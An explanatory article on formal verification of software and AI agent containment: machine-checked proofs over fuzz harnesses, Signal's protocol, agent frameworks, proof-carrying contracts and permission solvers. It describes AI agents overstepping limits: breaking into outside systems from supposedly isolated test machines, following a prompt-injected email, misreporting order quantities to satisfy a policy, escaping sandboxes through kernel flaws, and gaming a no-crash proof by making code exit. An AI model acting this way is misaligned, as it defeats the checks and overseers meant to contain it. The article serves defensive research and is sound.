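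The theorem also doesn't depend on how likely each input is, whereas a failure rate inferred from clean trials does. Many fuzzers keep any input that reaches a new part of the code and then make small changes to it, so they don't choose inputs the way users do. The theorem covers every input, whether it comes from a user or an attacker.

The theorem includes a liveness property, because the program must finish as well as avoid crashing. A fuzzer can stop a run that exceeds a time limit, but the timeout doesn't show whether the run would have ended a minute later.

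### From harness to theorem

A C program that reads past the end of an array often keeps running with whatever data is there, so a fuzzer could miss the fault. OSS-Fuzz projects therefore compile their code with sanitizers, which insert checks that stop the program immediately on an invalid memory access or undefined operation. Anthropic and Theorem did the same. Because the sanitizers turn many kinds of fault into crashes, the single condition that the program never crashes rules out all of them.

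The pipeline, called OSS-Verify, compiles the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, a processor design with a relatively simple instruction set. Theorem had already written formal descriptions of RISC-V and of how Linux runs a program. These descriptions and the program's instructions make up the system model. The pipeline generates the theorem mechanically from this model, so nobody writes a specification by hand. Claude then writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's proof checker accepts or rejects it.

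Proving properties of compiled code is laborious because it requires reasoning about individual machine instructions, but it removes the need to trust the compiler. If the compiler mistranslates the source code, the mistake is in the instructions that the proof covers.

Some harnesses test for more than crashes. A harness for a compression library may compress its input, decompress the result and fail if the output differs from the original. As Lim and colleagues point out, a proof that such a harness never fails also proves that the round trip returns the original data for every input below the size limit. The proof doesn't show that the compressed version is smaller, since a library that copied its input unchanged would also pass.

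### When a proof fails

When a proof attempt fails, the theorem may still be true, but Claude hasn't yet found a strong enough invariant, as happened with the payment agent's corrected guard. Claude then has to look for another proof. It's also possible that some input crashes the program, in which case no proof exists. Lim and colleagues report that when Claude finds such a bug, it patches the library, the pipeline generates a new theorem about the patched program, and Claude tries to prove it.

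An agent that is allowed to edit the program can ensure it never crashes by making it ignore its input and exit. Anthropic and Theorem therefore penalised patches and gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects. They also logged and audited every patch.

The work uncovered hundreds of bugs. Some appear only when the input is tens of megabytes long, so a fuzzer is unlikely to find them. According to Anthropic, some of the bugs had gone undetected for years.

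Each theorem is about one exact program, so even a small patch requires a new proof. Once the checker accepts that proof, the whole guarantee is restored, while a tester who follows Littlewood's rule has to start again from zero failure-free trials.

### What a proof used to cost

The usual example of how much human effort verification takes is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware). Lim and colleagues estimate that it took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives its size as 8,700 lines of C and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of C. Over 20 person-years, that is about 435 lines of C verified per person per year. Most open-source libraries have thousands of lines or more and change often, so few projects could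 consider verification at that rate.

In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argued that language models are unusually well suited to writing proofs, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof they produce. He expected that deciding what to prove would become the hard part.

Ten months later, Claude had written about 180 million lines of proof for the OSS-Fuzz libraries, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the theorems concern 239 entry points, each the starting function of a fuzz harness. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, three times as many as the whole seL4 proof.

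The longer OSS-Verify proofs establish much less than the seL4 proof. The seL4 proof is a refinement proof, which shows that every step of the C code matches a step that an abstract description of the kernel permits. The kernel therefore does what its description requires, whereas most of the OSS-Verify theorems show only that a program finishes without crashing. Proof length mainly reflects the level of detail, and it matters less when no person has to write or review the proof.

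category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a smaller proof, about a blockchain (a shared ledger of payments). The network accepts a transaction first and executes it later, and every accepted transaction must still be able to pay its processing fee at execution. This is close to the payment agent's problem, since an account can commit to several payments before any money leaves it. The proof took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025. The company now says it would not be surprised if AI agents could do more than 95% of that work. The company knows the proof well, but it has not measured this figure.

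Proofs still cost money to generate. Lim and colleagues list improvements that OSS-Verify needs, including using fewer tokens (the units of text by which AI companies charge) and reusing proofs when several libraries depend on the same code.

### One harness, one way to use a library

The theorem covers every input to the harness, but the harness may use the library in only one way. Lim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small invented library for reading data from a stream. A program opens the stream, reads from it in any number of pieces and closes it. The library tracks the total length of the data, *cap*, and the current position, *pos*. If a program requests more bytes than remain, the library should reduce the request to cap − pos, but it mistakenly reduces it only to cap.

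The fuzz harness opens the stream, reads once and closes it. At the first read, pos is 0, so cap and cap − pos are equal and the faulty code behaves correctly. The theorem about this harness is true for every input, and a prover can prove it. But a program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream runs into the bug:

| Call | Position before | Bytes copied | Bytes read past the end |
|---|---|---|---|
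| read 40 | 0 | 0 to 39 | 0 |
| read 40 | 40 | 40 to 79 | 16 |

The payment agent tests that settled each reservation before making the next had the same blind spot. Restating them as a theorem would have extended them to purchases of every size, but it would not have revealed the fault.

Lim and colleagues propose a different kind of harness, which they call a verification harness, that treats its input as a list of instructions. One byte selects an operation (open, read or close) and the next supplies a value, such as how many bytes to read. The harness tracks whether a stream is open and skips any operation that would break the library's rules, such as reading from a closed stream. Every permitted sequence of calls then corresponds to some input, so a theorem about all inputs becomes a theorem about all programs that use the library properly.

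Proving that theorem for the stream library requires an inductive invariant, pos ≤ cap. It holds when the stream opens, because pos is 0. With the correct code, a read advances pos by at most cap − pos, so the new position is still at most cap. With the faulty code, a read can take pos from 40 to 80 when cap is 64, so the proof fails at the line that contains the bug.

Lim and colleagues used AI agents to write verification harnesses for 29 of the 32 libraries whose OSS-Verify proofs were public, and then reviewed the harnesses by hand. They also measured what share of each library's functions the two kinds of harness call. These are some of the better-known libraries:

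| Library | Purpose | Fuzz harness | Verification harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| zlib | compression | 58.0% | 93.2% |
| bzip2 | compression | 33.3% | 100% |
| zstd | compression | 30.3% | 90.4% |
| libpcap | capturing network traffic | 9.4% | 88.7% |
| cJSON | reading and writing data files | 6.5% | 100% |
| Varnish | speeding up websites | 0.7% | 71.7% |

The average over all 29 was 22.1% for the fuzz harnesses and 89.3% for the verification harnesses. Even the 22.1% overstates how thoroughly the fuzz harnesses test the libraries, because a harness can call every function in a library but in only one order. When the researchers fuzzed the libraries with the new harnesses, they found new bugs, though they don't say how many.

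Lim and colleagues haven't yet proved the stronger theorems, and they published their harnesses as open challenges. A fuzz harness follows a fixed path from a fresh start, but a verification harness allows call sequences of any length, in which each call starts from the state left by earlier calls. The prover has to find an invariant that covers every state a well-behaved program could produce, which for a real library may involve complicated structures in memory. They left out the cryptographic libraries OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, each of which has more than 2,000 functions, because a harness of that size would be too large for people to review properly. An unreviewed harness would be a poor specification because a mistaken rule could exclude the calls that fail.

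### The machine in the theorem and the machine in use

The theorems about OSS-Fuzz libraries also apply only to RISC-V programs that contain their own copy of musl, a compact version of the standard C library. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM", and usually with a different standard library, glibc. A proof about the RISC-V version is good evidence about an x86 version built from the same source code, but the conclusion about x86 is an inference because the compiler produces different instructions and the library calls different code in glibc. The programs are also single-threaded, meaning they run one stream of instructions, so the theorems don't cover faults that arise when several threads use a library at the same time.

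The security company Zellic and its partner V12 started work on x86 in mid-September 2026. By the end of October they had a Lean proof about a complete run of an x86 program that uses glibc, which they believe is the first published. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) partly explains why this is harder than working with musl on RISC-V. Before a simple C program reaches its first line, glibc on x86 typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl does on RISC-V. One function it calls compares two pieces of text. The musl version for RISC-V has 14 instructions, including 4 jumps. The version that glibc selected for Zellic's processor has 316, including 45 jumps, because its programmers optimised it for speed.

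The resulting theorem has more conditions than the RISC-V theorems. It requires every run that reaches the main part of the program to end in a specified way, but allows a run to crash or get stuck while glibc starts up. Leip lists several assumptions, including that the processor matches the one in the development machine and that the operating system never refuses certain requests for memory. Zellic's result shows that proofs about real x86 programs are possible, though so far on a much smaller scale than the 123 libraries.

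Fuzzing can help to check assumptions like these. *Keel* (2026) presents a program that checks proofs about the safety of other programs and is designed to run inside the core of Linux. Its developers proved it correct, then fuzzed it alongside an existing checker that has no such proof. They fed both about 64 million altered proof files. The existing checker had at least five bugs that fuzzing could reveal, two of which the developers found only by fuzzing, while Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory. The fuzzing tested the proof's assumption that the C code, once compiled and running in real memory, behaves as its formal description says.

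### Beyond crashes: Signal

Fuzzing depends on failures that show up while the program is running, and many security failures don't. If a coding error lets an eavesdropper work out the key to a conversation, the messages still arrive and nothing crashes. A fuzz harness can't supply the theorem for such a failure, so someone has to write the specification.

Google DeepMind did this for libsignal, the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. In *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent writes the specification in Lean under human guidance, and a team of other agents searches for proofs without human help. Lean's proof checker accepts a proof only if it matches the specification that people approved. The proofs are about machine code for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM instruction set that most smartphones use.

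They cover Signal's handshake, in which two people's devices agree on a secret key, and its Triple Ratchet, which keeps replacing the keys as the conversation continues. The properties include authentication, meaning that the users are really talking to each other, and secrecy of the handshake. They also include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means that a conversation can become private again after a break-in, once the devices have exchanged new keys.

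Researchers can prove such properties of a protocol's design without examining any code, but a coding error can then undermine a sound design. Chaudhuri and colleagues say theirs are the first proofs to connect guarantees about a protocol to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. Some are symbolic proofs, which treat encryption as unbreakable without the key and show that an attacker still could not obtain a secret by intercepting and altering messages. Others are computational proofs, which put an upper limit on an attacker's chance of breaking the encryption itself. These generally assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, and examining the code cannot confirm this.

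The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. (The announcement, Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (2026), gives the figure as "over three million".) These depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of AArch64 that people have to trust, or one line for every 250 lines of proof. That is far less to read than the proof, but still a lot to check for mistakes. OSS-Verify needs less writing because it generates its theorems from existing harnesses, but those theorems are less informative about security.

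Both projects verified only a harness. DeepMind's is a program that uses libsignal for sessions and messages between two people, and EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that it doesn't cover all of libsignal. The guarantees don't automatically extend to the library's other functions or to the rest of the app, where a fault could expose messages before the library encrypts them.

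### Rules that nobody has written down

The faulty payment agent spent 120 from a budget of 100 without crashing. A fuzzer looking for crashes would have missed the fault, and the theorem that the agent never crashes would have been true. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) studies faults of this type, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, which the paper calls invariants. An oracle is a way of telling whether a test run went wrong. A crash can serve as an oracle for almost any program, but the rule that an agent must stay within its budget is specific to that agent. If its developers never wrote the rule down, a testing tool can't check the agent's behaviour against it, and a prover can't prove that the agent follows it.

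A language model can try to infer a program's rules from its code and documentation, then look for places where the program breaks them. In one study of four ways to find logic bugs with language models, the simplest methods worked best. The study covered both detecting known bugs and discovering new ones.

Like other testing, this search can't establish that a program has no logic bugs. But to explain why something is a bug, someone has to state the rule that the program broke. The developers can then add that rule to a fuzz harness as an assertion, for example that spent + pending never exceeds 100, so that a fuzzer can detect violations. OSS-Verify's theorems already cover failed assertions, so a prover could also try to prove that this one never fails.

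## Can limits on an AI agent be proved without proving anything about its model?

The proof that the payment agent stays within its budget does not depend on how the agent chooses its purchases. It covers reservations of any size, so it holds whether a language model chooses the amount or the amount is picked at random. The guard on reservations, which is ordinary software, maintains the invariant.

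Designers of AI agents can use this to avoid relying on tests of the AI model. They assume that the model may output any action, then prove that the software around it keeps the invariant anyway. The proof still applies if a developer replaces the model.

A language model only produces text, so every agent needs a program, called an agent framework, to send the model prompts, read its replies and carry out the actions they request, such as opening a file or making a payment. The framework can enforce limits on those actions, and this can be proved without proving anything about the model. Researchers and companies have proved that a framework enforces its limits, required a proof for each action before it happens, and used solvers to check lists of permissions.

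### An AI model that may do anything

Moon and Varshney (2026) prove in *Containment Verification* that an agent framework enforces its limits. They compare this kind of protection to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity when active control is lost, regardless of what has gone wrong elsewhere.

The proof is written in Dafny and represents the AI model as a procedure with no body. The procedure's declaration gives only the type of its result, Action, so Dafny has to allow for every value of that type. Verification engineers call this technique *havoc*. The proof contains nothing about the model's training, ability or intentions.

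When the AI model requests an action, the framework responds with a boundary event. This is either an effect on the outside world, such as reading a particular file, or, if the framework rejects the action, an event with no effect. The policy is a formula Π(s, a, e, s′), where s is the framework's state before the step, a is the action, e is the event and s′ is the state afterwards. For the payment agent, a might be a request to reserve 60, and e would be either the reservation or a refusal. Π could require spent + pending to be at most 100 in s′.

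A real framework has many details that don't matter to the policy, so Moon and Varshney use refinement to connect two state machines. The abstract machine contains little more than the policy needs. The concrete machine describes how the framework operates. Write t for an abstract state, f for an abstract event and P for the policy on the abstract machine. A relation R pairs abstract states with the concrete states they stand for, and a relation Q does the same for events. There are three obligations:

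1. The two starting states correspond: R(t₀, s₀).
2. Suppose R(t, s), and the concrete machine can respond to action a with event e and move to s′. Then the abstract machine can respond to the same action with some event f and move to some state t′, where Q(f, e) and R(t′, s′).
3. For any two steps matched in this way, P(t, a, f, t′) ⇒ Π(s, a, e, s′).

The soundness theorem has one more premise, which is that the abstract machine satisfies P at every step for every possible sequence of actions. The conclusion is that for any sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, the concrete machine satisfies

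Π(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) for every i

The theorem means that every effect the framework produces complies with the policy, whatever the AI model outputs. The proof is by induction. The two machines start in matching states, and the second obligation guarantees that each concrete step has a matching abstract step with the same action. The abstract machine is safe for every sequence of actions, including the one the framework follows, and the third obligation carries that safety over to the framework. However clever an AI model's plan is, the model can only carry it out through some sequence of actions, and the theorem covers all of them.

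### Three limits on a small framework

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, an open-source framework designed to be as small as possible. An AI model running in it can request four types of action. The policy places three limits on what follows:

- The agent reads files only inside a chosen workspace folder.
- It calls only tools on an approved list.
- It stops after a fixed number of steps.

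A pipeline of Claude models did most of the formal work by reading the source code, writing the two state machines and the relations between them, and repairing proofs that Dafny rejected. Moon and Varshney ran it four times on two agents, one that reads files and one that looks up documents to answer questions. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens. Dafny then checked each path through an agent's program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. The checks were this quick because the proof covers a few types of action and a short program, and the AI model adds nothing to the proof's size. Larger frameworks such as LangChain, with dozens of action types, would need more cases, and nobody has yet shown that the method scales to them.

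The theorem applies to the concrete state machine, which leaves out timing, hardware and programs running at the same time. Dafny translates the verified program into Python, and no proof connects the state machine to the Python as it runs. Moon and Varshney therefore tested the Python program with both permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. The safety of the running Python is thus inferred from behaviour, as it was for Khan's compiled budget program.

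The exact wording of a limit also matters. The formal version of the file limit requires each file's path to start with the workspace folder's path. On most operating systems, two dots in a path mean "the folder above", so /work/../private/keys starts with /work but leads outside it. The condition confines the agent to its folder only if other code resolves such paths before the check.

### An effect that nobody was watching

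One of the four runs, for the agent that looks up documents, produced a specification that passed every automatic check but left the agent's most important effect unmonitored. This agent keeps a list of the documents it has read, and it should read only those on an approved list.

The pipeline started from a template with fields for tool calls and approved tools, but none for documents. In this run, the language model writing the specification could see the agent's source code. It recognised that reading a document is not a tool call, and wrote a description in which the list of tool calls never changes. The safety condition was:

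every entry in the list of tool calls is an approved tool

The list stays empty in every reachable state, so the condition is always true. Dafny proved it, but the proof placed no limit on which documents the agent could read. A specification that a system satisfies for an uninteresting reason like this is called vacuous.

The pipeline ran three checks before accepting a specification. It confirmed that Dafny could read the file, that the proof failed without most of the invariant and the proof steps, and that the proof failed with a plausible mistake inserted. The faulty specification passed because other parts of the proof had real content, so damaging them made the proof fail. None of the checks tested whether each safety condition had anything to apply to.

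In another run, Moon and Varshney hid the source code from the language model to stop it from writing a specification that merely described what the code already did. The model had only the template's fields to work with, so it used "tool calls" to stand for documents read and "approved tools" for approved documents. The names were wrong, but the condition did limit the documents. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that every list mentioned in a safety condition is non-empty in at least one reachable state.

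### Does a universal guarantee outrank a test?

Moon and Varshney rank guarantees by the adversarial scenarios they cover. An empirical guarantee covers the inputs that someone tested. A distributional one covers a stated distribution of inputs, and a universal one covers every value of the action type. If S is the set of scenarios covered, the ranking is

S(empirical) ⊆ S(distributional) ⊆ S(universal)

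They put red teaming (people deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) and sandboxes (which restrict what a program can reach on a computer) at the empirical level. They put training methods that aim to make AI models behave well at the distributional level. Containment verification is the only method they list as universal.

The ranking makes sense for a single property at a single boundary. If a proof shows that no requested action makes the framework read outside a folder, testers who try a thousand requests will learn nothing new about that property of the machine described in the proof. But the ranked methods mostly concern different properties. Suppose testers hold 1,000 conversations with a sales agent to find out whether it lies to customers, and a proof covers every file the agent could try to open. The proof covers far more cases, but it provides no evidence about lying, so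 it can't replace any of the conversations.

The inclusion can fail even for one property. Testers attack the whole running system, so they might get the agent to read a forbidden file through a flaw in the operating system. The theorem doesn't cover this, because it applies only to effects that pass through the framework's actions. Moon and Varshney recommend combining their method with sandboxes, tests and training, which is easier to defend than the ranking.

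Two of the placements are also doubtful. Training doesn't by itself produce a statement about how often a model will fail on a given distribution of inputs, whereas a Lumos certificate contains one. Sandboxes in common use rely on audits and testing, but a sandbox can also have a proof. The seL4 kernel, which controls access to memory, has a machine-checked one. The strength of a guarantee depends on what someone has proved about the component.

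### A proof attached to every action

An approved list of tools is easy to enforce, but many safety conditions are hard to turn into a list of permitted actions. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* gives the example of a self-driving car. The rule that the car must not crash is easy to state, but listing every situation in which braking or accelerating would lead to a crash is much harder. A policy's author has to do that analysis in advance and is likely to forbid some safe actions or allow some dangerous ones.

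The alternative is to specify only what must remain true and have the agent prove that each action will keep it true. This approach comes from proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula published in 1997. In Necula's scheme, the supplier of a program also provides a proof that it is safe, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. The recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier or construct the proof. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* applies the same division of work to individual actions by an AI agent.

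In its main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The family can't inspect the agent, and the agency may have interests of its own. The two sides sign a formal contract with three clauses that must hold at every moment:

- The agent has committed at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
- It has disclosed the passport to nobody except the consulate.
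- Every hotel it has booked has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The agent runs inside a sandbox called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only by asking the Airlock to call a tool. The Airlock holds the passport and a separate payment of 300 euros for the agency. Each request must include a proof written in Lean.

Write C(s) for the statement that state s satisfies all three clauses. Each tool comes with a formal description D, where D(s, s′) means that a call starting in state s might put the system in state s′ at some moment before it finishes. The Airlock itself works out what the agent has to prove. For every state s that satisfies C and fits the information the agent can see:

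1. There is at least one s′ for which D(s, s′) is true.
2. For every s′, D(s, s′) ⇒ C(s′).

The second line requires that nothing the call might do, even halfway through, can break a clause. Without the first line, the Airlock could run a call that the tool's description did not cover, because D would be false for every s′ and the second line would be true automatically.

### One booking refused, another accepted

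The agent starts with no money committed and first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere for 260 euros, because the hotel pays the agency a commission. The price is within the 2,000-euro budget, but the Belvedere has no recorded rating, so completing the booking would break the clause on ratings. The statement to be proved is therefore false, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock blocks the call.

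Ratings come from what the contract calls an expert, here an AI model with a prompt both sides agreed on when they signed. The agent asks the expert to rate the Belvedere and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same 5, because the Airlock recorded the first answer.

The agent then requests a rating for the Hotel Aurora, which gets an 8, and asks to book it for 900 euros. The proof has to cover the state both before and after the booking goes through. The amount committed is at most 900, which is below 2,000. The only new hotel has a rating of 8, which is at least 7, and the passport has not moved. Lean's automation can prove statements this simple, so the agent supplies a proof and the Airlock makes the booking.

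If the agent next tried to spend 1,200 euros on another room, it would have to prove that 900 + 1,200 ≤ 2,000, and it would fail. The contract doesn't limit individual payments, so the agent can divide the money as it likes and change its plan after each answer, provided it can prove that the total stays within the budget.

The same rule handles the rest of the session:

| Request | Result | Reason |
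|---|---|---|
| Book the Belvedere for 260 euros | refused | no qualifying rating |
| Book the Aurora for 900 euros | accepted | within budget, rated 8 |
| Send the passport to an address given in an email | refused | recipient isn't the consulate |
| Collect the agency's 300 euros | refused | visa still pending |
| Collect it after the consulate grants the visa | accepted | bookings and visa complete |

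The email was a prompt injection, a message that an attacker plants to redirect an AI agent. The agent followed it and the Airlock didn't detect the attack, but the request still failed, for the same kind of reason as the Belvedere booking.

### Why the agent has to find the proof

Proofs can be very hard to find, and no general procedure can decide the truth of every such statement. Checking a proof only means confirming each step, so the Airlock contains a small proof checker and leaves the searching to the agent. The agent can use Lean's automation, its own AI model or a separate model that specialises in proofs.

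This keeps the difficult and unreliable work out of the trusted base. If the prover is bad, the agent may be useless, but it still can't break the contract. A more capable prover lets the agent do more without changing what people have to trust.

Just before making each call, the agent proves that the call preserves C, so nobody has to prove in advance that every permitted call does. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* proves by induction that C always holds, for any agent and any sequence of requests, including hostile ones, provided that C is true at the start and the Airlock's own actions preserve it. Lean has checked the proofs.

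A price may change or a hotel may cancel while the agent looks for a proof. The Airlock therefore takes regular control steps, in which it reads the current state and intervenes if waiting could break the contract. Otherwise it waits. Each request specifies how many control steps may pass before the call runs, and its proof must cover every state the system could reach in that time. Allowing more steps gives the agent more time to find a proof, but the proof is harder because it must cover more states. The Airlock also uses control steps to end the contract and refund the 300 euros if the agent hasn't finished within 30 days.

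The clauses concern records, such as the amount the Airlock has noted as committed. The family cares about the amount that leaves its account. Connecting the two takes a chain of inequalities:

amount charged ≤ amount recorded ≤ 2,000

The agent's proofs establish the second inequality. The first depends on the Airlock recording each payment before it sends the instruction, and on the payment provider never charging more than the instruction allows. Someone has to vouch for the provider, because no proof inside the Airlock can guarantee what the provider does.

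*Proof-Carrying Contracts* leaves open how well this would work in practice. It sets out what an evaluation should measure, including whether agents find proofs in time and complete useful work at an acceptable cost. The evaluation would have to count completed tasks as well as violations, because otherwise an Airlock that refused everything would score well.

### Solvers that check permissions

Companies already use a simpler approach, in which people or AI models write a list of permissions and a solver checks it. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a gateway between an agent and its tools. AWS starts from the view that developers should treat the language model as an untrusted actor, so the gateway blocks every tool call unless a policy allows it.

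The policies are written in Cedar, a language that AWS designed to be easy to analyse. One policy might allow a bulk discount to platinum customers who order at least 50 items. Cedar has no loops and stores nothing between requests, so a tool can translate a policy into a formula, allow(r), which is true when the policy allows request r. Analysing the formula covers all possible requests, as AWS points out, while a developer's tests would cover only a few, such as whether Alice can view a particular document.

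AWS gives examples of mistakes that this analysis finds. One refund policy requires the customer to be in the gold tier and the platinum tier at once, so it can never allow anything. A discount policy applies to orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, which is every order. In a third example, one rule allows gold customers refunds below $100, but another forbids gold and platinum customers refunds below $500. In Cedar, a prohibition always overrides a permission, so the first rule has no effect.

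The analysis can also compare two versions of a policy. Suppose the old version allows discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited-edition products. Someone changes the exception so that it applies only if the order also exceeds 200 items. The extra condition makes the policy look stricter. To find out, the solver searches for a request that satisfies

new(r) and not old(r)

One solution is an order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old policy refused and the new one allows. The same is true of every limited-edition order from 50 to 200 items, so the change made the policy looser.

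Solvers can do this quickly enough for routine use. According to AWS, a solver-based tool called Zelkova checks access policies for its customers' cloud accounts and stored data. One check is whether a policy makes something public, which can mean allowing access from more than a set number of internet addresses. *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* reports that this check took less than three seconds for 99.999% of the policies evaluated.

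This speed is useful when language models write the policies. AWS has a language model translate plain English into Cedar, then uses the analysis to send mistakes back for correction. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduces a similar tool for rules written in its Common Expression Language. Google is concerned that an AI agent may write a policy that fits the existing tests too closely and fails on other requests.

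The solver's results cover only the policy, so the gateway that enforces it needs separate evidence. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* gives the example of Cedar, whose developers both proved properties of a formal description of the language and tested whether the real implementation agreed with it. AWS lets operators run a policy in a mode that records its decisions without enforcing them. Observing an agent in this mode can show whether the policy would block legitimate work, which a proof that it blocks certain requests does not show.

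A policy that checks one request at a time can't limit a total on its own. An agent allowed to issue refunds of up to $499 could give away $499,000 in a thousand refunds. To prevent this, other software has to keep a running total, including pending payments, and supply it with each request.

### When an agent asks for more access

Fixed permissions can be too narrow for a task, and an operator who loosens them by hand may go too far. NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, a system for running AI agents, includes a policy prover for this situation. The operator sets an outer boundary, and the prover searches for an action that satisfies

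allowed(r) and not boundary(r)

If the permissions allow an action that exceeds the boundary, the prover reports a specific example, which a reviewer can judge more easily than the whole policy. Otherwise, the permissions stay within the boundary. When adding the prover, zredlined (2026), a developer on the project, described a test in which it detected both a route by which data could leave the sandbox and a way around a write restriction.

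NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* explains how an agent can request access while it works. When OpenShell blocks a network request, the agent receives a structured explanation and can propose a narrow new rule, such as one that lets it update files in the documentation folder of one code repository. A developer outside the sandbox approves or rejects the rule. The agent can give its reasons, but the approval applies only to the rule itself, so a persuasive argument can't widen what the rule permits.

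Each time someone approves a rule, the system that earlier checks covered changes. For the boundary to be an invariant, approving a rule must preserve it, like every other step, and someone must run the prover again on the new permissions.

A set of permissions can pass all these checks and still be wrong. In Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, Byron Cook of AWS says he worries most about silent failures, in which the agent looks correct but a gap in its policy means it is "technically authorised to do something its designers never intended".

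### Harm within the limits

A permitted action can still do damage. PocketFlow's policy limits which tools an agent may call but not what it does with them, so an agent with an approved email tool could send a confidential file to anyone. A stricter policy could restrict the recipients, but the agent could still send something harmful to an approved one. The travel agent could satisfy every clause and still work against the family by choosing the most expensive hotel that has a rating of 7 and pays the agency a commission.

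Honesty is harder still to express as a limit on actions. A formula can refer to a message's recipient, its length or whether it contains a particular word, because a program can calculate these from the message. No known formula over actions captures whether the message is true, which depends on the world, or whether it is misleading, which depends on what the reader will conclude from it. For this reason, Moon and Varshney place truthfulness, deception and manipulation outside the scope of their method.

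A dishonest agent can also weaken limits that seem unrelated to honesty. In AWS's discount policy, the customer's tier comes from a login token that the language model can't alter, but the order quantity comes from the model's request. If the agent reports 50 items for an order of 10, the request satisfies the policy. The limit then depends on whether the discount tool checks the reported quantity against the real order.

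*Proof-Carrying Contracts* uses agreed AI models, called experts, for judgements that have no formula. If an expert gives a hotel an 8, the proof establishes that the agreed model gave that rating, not that the hotel is good. A hotel could write its description to get a high rating. Confidence in the expert has to come from testing it on difficult and deceptive examples, which is behavioural inference about an AI model, and the rest of the design avoids that kind of inference.

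### "Run any command"

The guarantee is also less informative when the actions an agent can request are broadly defined. If an agent can request "read file x" or "pay amount n", a policy can restrict x and n. But many agents, particularly those that write software, can request "run command c", where c is any text that the computer will execute. A single command can delete files, send data over the internet or start another program.

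If an agent has a general command tool, a proof that its framework runs commands only through that tool can be valid, but it excludes almost nothing. Moon and Varshney write that such a tool "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive", meaning that the agent is only as safe as the tool. Restricting the commands is difficult because a harmless-looking one can run a script that the agent wrote earlier, and no program can determine in every case what another program will do.

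OpenShell deals with this by checking effects at a lower level. The agent can run anything inside its sandbox, but the operating system's kernel controls which files and network connections the agent and any programs it writes or starts can reach. A supervisor outside the sandbox checks network requests, and for some kinds of traffic it can allow reading while blocking writing. It also keeps real passwords and keys away from the agent, adding them only to requests that pass the check. This restores meaningful limits, but they depend on the kernel and the supervisor working correctly.

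### Effects that bypass the check

All these designs assume that the agent can affect the world only through the checked interface. Computer security specialists have called this principle complete mediation since the 1970s. Moon and Varshney call their version effect exclusivity, and *Proof-Carrying Contracts* includes it in its isolation assumption. AWS's policies likewise apply only to tool calls that go through its gateway.

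If the assumption fails, the proof remains valid but no longer protects anyone. If the travel agent found a way to use the agency's credit card directly, the Airlock's record would stay below 2,000 euros and every check would pass while the real spending rose. People may also overlook that even a correctly isolated agent sends information outside if its AI model runs on another company's servers. That company receives everything in the prompts, so the parties have to decide whether it may see the information.

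The assumption has failed in practice. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that test systems it had believed to be isolated were connected to the internet, and that its AI models had used them to break into real outside systems. A proof about what those models were permitted to do would not have revealed the connection.

An agent could also escape its limits through flaws in the layers below its framework. Moon and Varshney point to Copy Fail, a Linux kernel vulnerability that researchers disclosed in April 2026 after it had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade. It let a user gain privileges they shouldn't have had. An agent that could exploit such a flaw might escape a sandbox without requesting any forbidden action from its framework.

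Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee doesn't weaken as AI models become more capable. That is true of the theorem, which already allows for every possible action, but the theorem assumes that all effects pass through the interface. This assumption becomes harder to rely on as models improve, because a more capable model is more likely to find a flaw in the kernel or a forgotten network connection. Operators can reduce the risk by putting a verified framework inside a separate sandbox and removing network routes the agent doesn't need. They also have to test the isolation on the actual machines, and again whenever the configuration changes.

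## Can properties of the neural network itself be proved?

Proofs about an agent's software hold whatever the AI model outputs, so they don't show what it will output. But a trained neural network is a fixed mathematical function. Its weights, the numbers it acquires in training, describe it completely, so people can prove things about it directly. This is difficult because nobody chose those numbers. A programmer can look for the payment agent's invariant by asking what the code is for, but a network may have millions of weights with no stated purpose.

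Most networks consist of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

Researchers have concentrated on a property called local robustness, because tiny changes to an input can make a network misclassify it. Treat an image x as a list of numbers, and write N(x) for the label the network gives it. The network is locally robust at x, within a distance ε, if

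for every x′ in which each number is within ε of the same number in x, N(x′) = N(x)

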